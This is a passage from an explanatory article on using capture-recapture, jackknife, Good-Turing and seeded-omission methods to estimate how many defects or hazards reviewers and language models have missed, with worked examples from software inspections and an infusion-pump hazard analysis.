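Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s, when Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied it to reviews of requirements and designs. Nobody knew how many defects those documents contained, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but this is weak evidence because they had missed the remaining defects themselves.

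A better test needs documents with a known number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had inspected each document separately. The researchers grouped these inspectors into every possible team of a given size and compared the estimate from each team's results with the true number of defects.

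The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard, which was a typical error of at most 20% and no extreme overestimates. For four or more, they recommended the jackknife, a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. It uses the number of items that only one reviewer found. In its simplest form, for $k$ reviewers,

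$$N = \text{items found} + \text{items found by one reviewer only} \times \frac{k-1}{k}$$

If four reviewers find 18 hazards in total, and four of those were each found by only one reviewer, the estimated total is 18 + 4 × 3/4 = 21. When many hazards are each found by only one reviewer, another reviewer would probably find more. Even this method's estimates were typically 27% too low with three inspectors.

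Later work broadly supports these findings but doesn't settle which formula is best. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field lacked practical experience. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors and favoured a different family of estimators. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that estimates were too low, and reduced the error with a correction based on past experience.

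Much of this evidence comes from documents that researchers had seeded with known defects. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that the method also needs testing on defects that arise naturally. The evidence applies even less directly to hazard lists, because a software defect is usually found when someone uses the program, whereas a missing hazard may stay hidden for years.

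### Estimates from model output

A test by Theodoro (2026) shows how much the choice of sources matters. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* compares estimates of how many AI agent actions were missing from incomplete logs with a full record. When Chapman's method was applied to two logs that had lost entries during the same outages, its 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimates were on average 54 actions too low, while the intervals were typically less than four actions wide.

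Theodoro then compared the logs with a different kind of record, the state of the system after the agents had finished. The same method now succeeded in 250 of the 277 runs, and a wider interval succeeded in 269. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them all as failures lowers the wider interval's success rate to 90%. In other tests the method failed without any sign of it in the output, so the only way to judge an estimate was to examine how the sources worked.

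For the pump, this suggests comparing sources that miss hazards for different reasons, such as incident reports and an analysis of control actions. Each source must still be able to find the hazards the other misses. If incident reports cover only old designs, they can't help count the hazards of a new touchscreen.

Running one model several times is a poor way to estimate how many items are missing. The security company Snyk (2026) had models search the same code for vulnerabilities five times with identical instructions. Of 161 findings outside its reference list, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 appeared in all five. Using those 80 findings, the simple jackknife would give an estimate of about 64 more vulnerabilities that no run had found. But many of the 80 may be false positives, which would indicate unreliable output rather than missing items.

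Repeated runs can also miss the same items. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the paper on the same tests, one configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 found every vulnerability on the reference list in ten of 17 categories and none in four others. The overlap between its runs could not indicate how many vulnerabilities it had missed in those four categories.

Items seen once are more informative when they come from real events. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) describes a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new:

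$$\text{chance of something new} \approx \frac{\text{items seen exactly once}}{\text{all observations}}$$

Suppose hospitals have sent 200 incident reports about similar pumps, and ten of them each describe a hazard that appears in no other report. The chance that the next report describes a new hazard is about 10/200, or 5%. The number of unreported hazards is still unknown, because one fairly common hazard or a thousand very rare ones could make up that 5%. The estimate also depends on hospitals continuing to use and report on pumps as they do now.

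### Removing items on purpose

Seeded omissions avoid the need for two independent reviewers. They play the part of the marked deer:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{seeded omissions found}}{\text{seeded omissions}} \qquad \text{real omissions} = \frac{\text{real omissions found}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

Suppose the pump team removes 20 items and the reviewers notice 8, a detection rate of 40%. If they also find 6 real omissions, there were probably about 6 / 0.4 = 15 in total, so about 9 are still missing.

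With only 20 seeds, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 22% to 61%. The total number of real omissions could therefore be between about 10 and 27, with 4 to 21 still unfound. This range is too narrow because it ignores chance variation in how many real omissions the reviewers found, which was six. If they had found 40 of 100 seeds, the range for the total would shrink to between 12 and 19, but a single pump document may not have 100 items to remove.

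The larger problem is that seeded omissions may be easier to notice than real ones. In 1972, the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed seeding programs with artificial defects. According to Briand and colleagues, John Musa and his co-authors later objected that such defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the pump's reviewers notice 40% of the seeds but only 20% of the real omissions, the six real omissions they found are 20% of a total of 30, so 24 remain instead of the 9 estimated from the seeds.

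The same problem probably applies to omissions. The team can only remove items it already knows about, and another knowledgeable reviewer is likely to think of them too. The most important hazards here are the ones neither the model nor the engineers thought of.

### Why a clean removal is difficult

Deleting an item completely is hard. When Fox and colleagues built their benchmark of clinical notes, they tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact. A panel of models checked each result, and 71 (56%) passed. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally. Removals that deliberately left a trace passed more often (114 of 151, or 75%). Repetition caused much of the difficulty, since 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.

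The two kinds of failure distort the estimate in opposite directions. If a removed fact still appears elsewhere in the document, a reviewer may be right not to report it as missing, so the measured detection rate is too low. Suppose 5 of the pump's 20 seeds were never fully removed, and none of the reviewers' 8 finds was among them. The real detection rate is then 8/15, or 53%, and the estimated total falls from 15 to about 11. A visible gap, such as a jump from test 13 to test 15, makes the omission easier to notice, so the measured detection rate is too high and the estimated total is too low.

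Keeping only the complete removals doesn't fully solve this, because it favours facts that the document mentions only once. Fox and colleagues warn that a benchmark built this way wouldn't represent the omissions found in practice.

For the pump, someone outside the review should remove every mention of each item and repair the numbering and cross-references. A second person should confirm that each item is gone and that the text still reads normally. The team must also keep the seeded copy separate from the real document, or it could release a test plan without the free-flow test.

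The number of seeds matters when the reviewer is a model. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the faults in programs with one fault each, but only 46% in programs with nine. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) reports the same pattern in a larger benchmark. Planting 20 seeds in one document could therefore make a model look worse than it would be on a nearly complete draft. However, these studies tested faults present in the code, and in AbsenceBench models did worse when fewer lines were missing. A team can avoid guessing which effect is stronger by removing one item from each of many copies of the document.

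### Deciding when to stop

A team can use an estimate to decide whether to do another review. It sets a minimum share of the hazards to find, then compares that with the number found divided by the estimated total. The independent reviewers found 16 of an estimated 20 hazards, or 80%, which meets a 70% minimum. If the true total is 25, the upper end of the interval, they have found only 64% and should continue. The reviewers who share a model have found 13 of 20, or 65%, although they seem to have found nearly everything.

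El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated this kind of rule for documents with 30 defects. They ran 1,000 inspections in each of 48 situations, varying the skill of the inspectors and the difficulty of the defects. Of the methods they tried, they recommended Chapman's. In 39 of the 48 situations, using it with a minimum of 57% led to better decisions than always accepting the document.

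The rule had modest success. It was right at least 70% of the time in only eight situations, and in all eight, always accepting the document would have worked at least as well. It did worst when two skilled inspectors reviewed a document with 20 hard defects and 10 easy ones. The inspectors typically found about 41% of the defects, but the estimated total was so low that the rule made the right decision only 2% of the time.

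It therefore makes sense to treat a high estimate as a reason to keep looking and a low one as only weak support for stopping. If the estimate is high, the team should first check for false items, failed matches and reviewers who looked for different things, then bring in a new kind of reviewer or source. If it is low, the team should ask why the lists agree so well. The team should also set the minimum before seeing the result, so that a launch date doesn't influence the choice.

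Even an accurate count of the missing hazards isn't enough for a hazard analysis, because it doesn't identify them. If about four remain, one of them might be free flow. Finding 80% of the defects may be acceptable in software that the manufacturer can easily correct later, but not when a single missing hazard could kill a patient.

An estimate also cannot show that a list is complete. If neither reviewer knows about the MRI scanner's magnet, the overlap between their lists and the resulting estimate will be the same whether or not the magnet can stop the pump.
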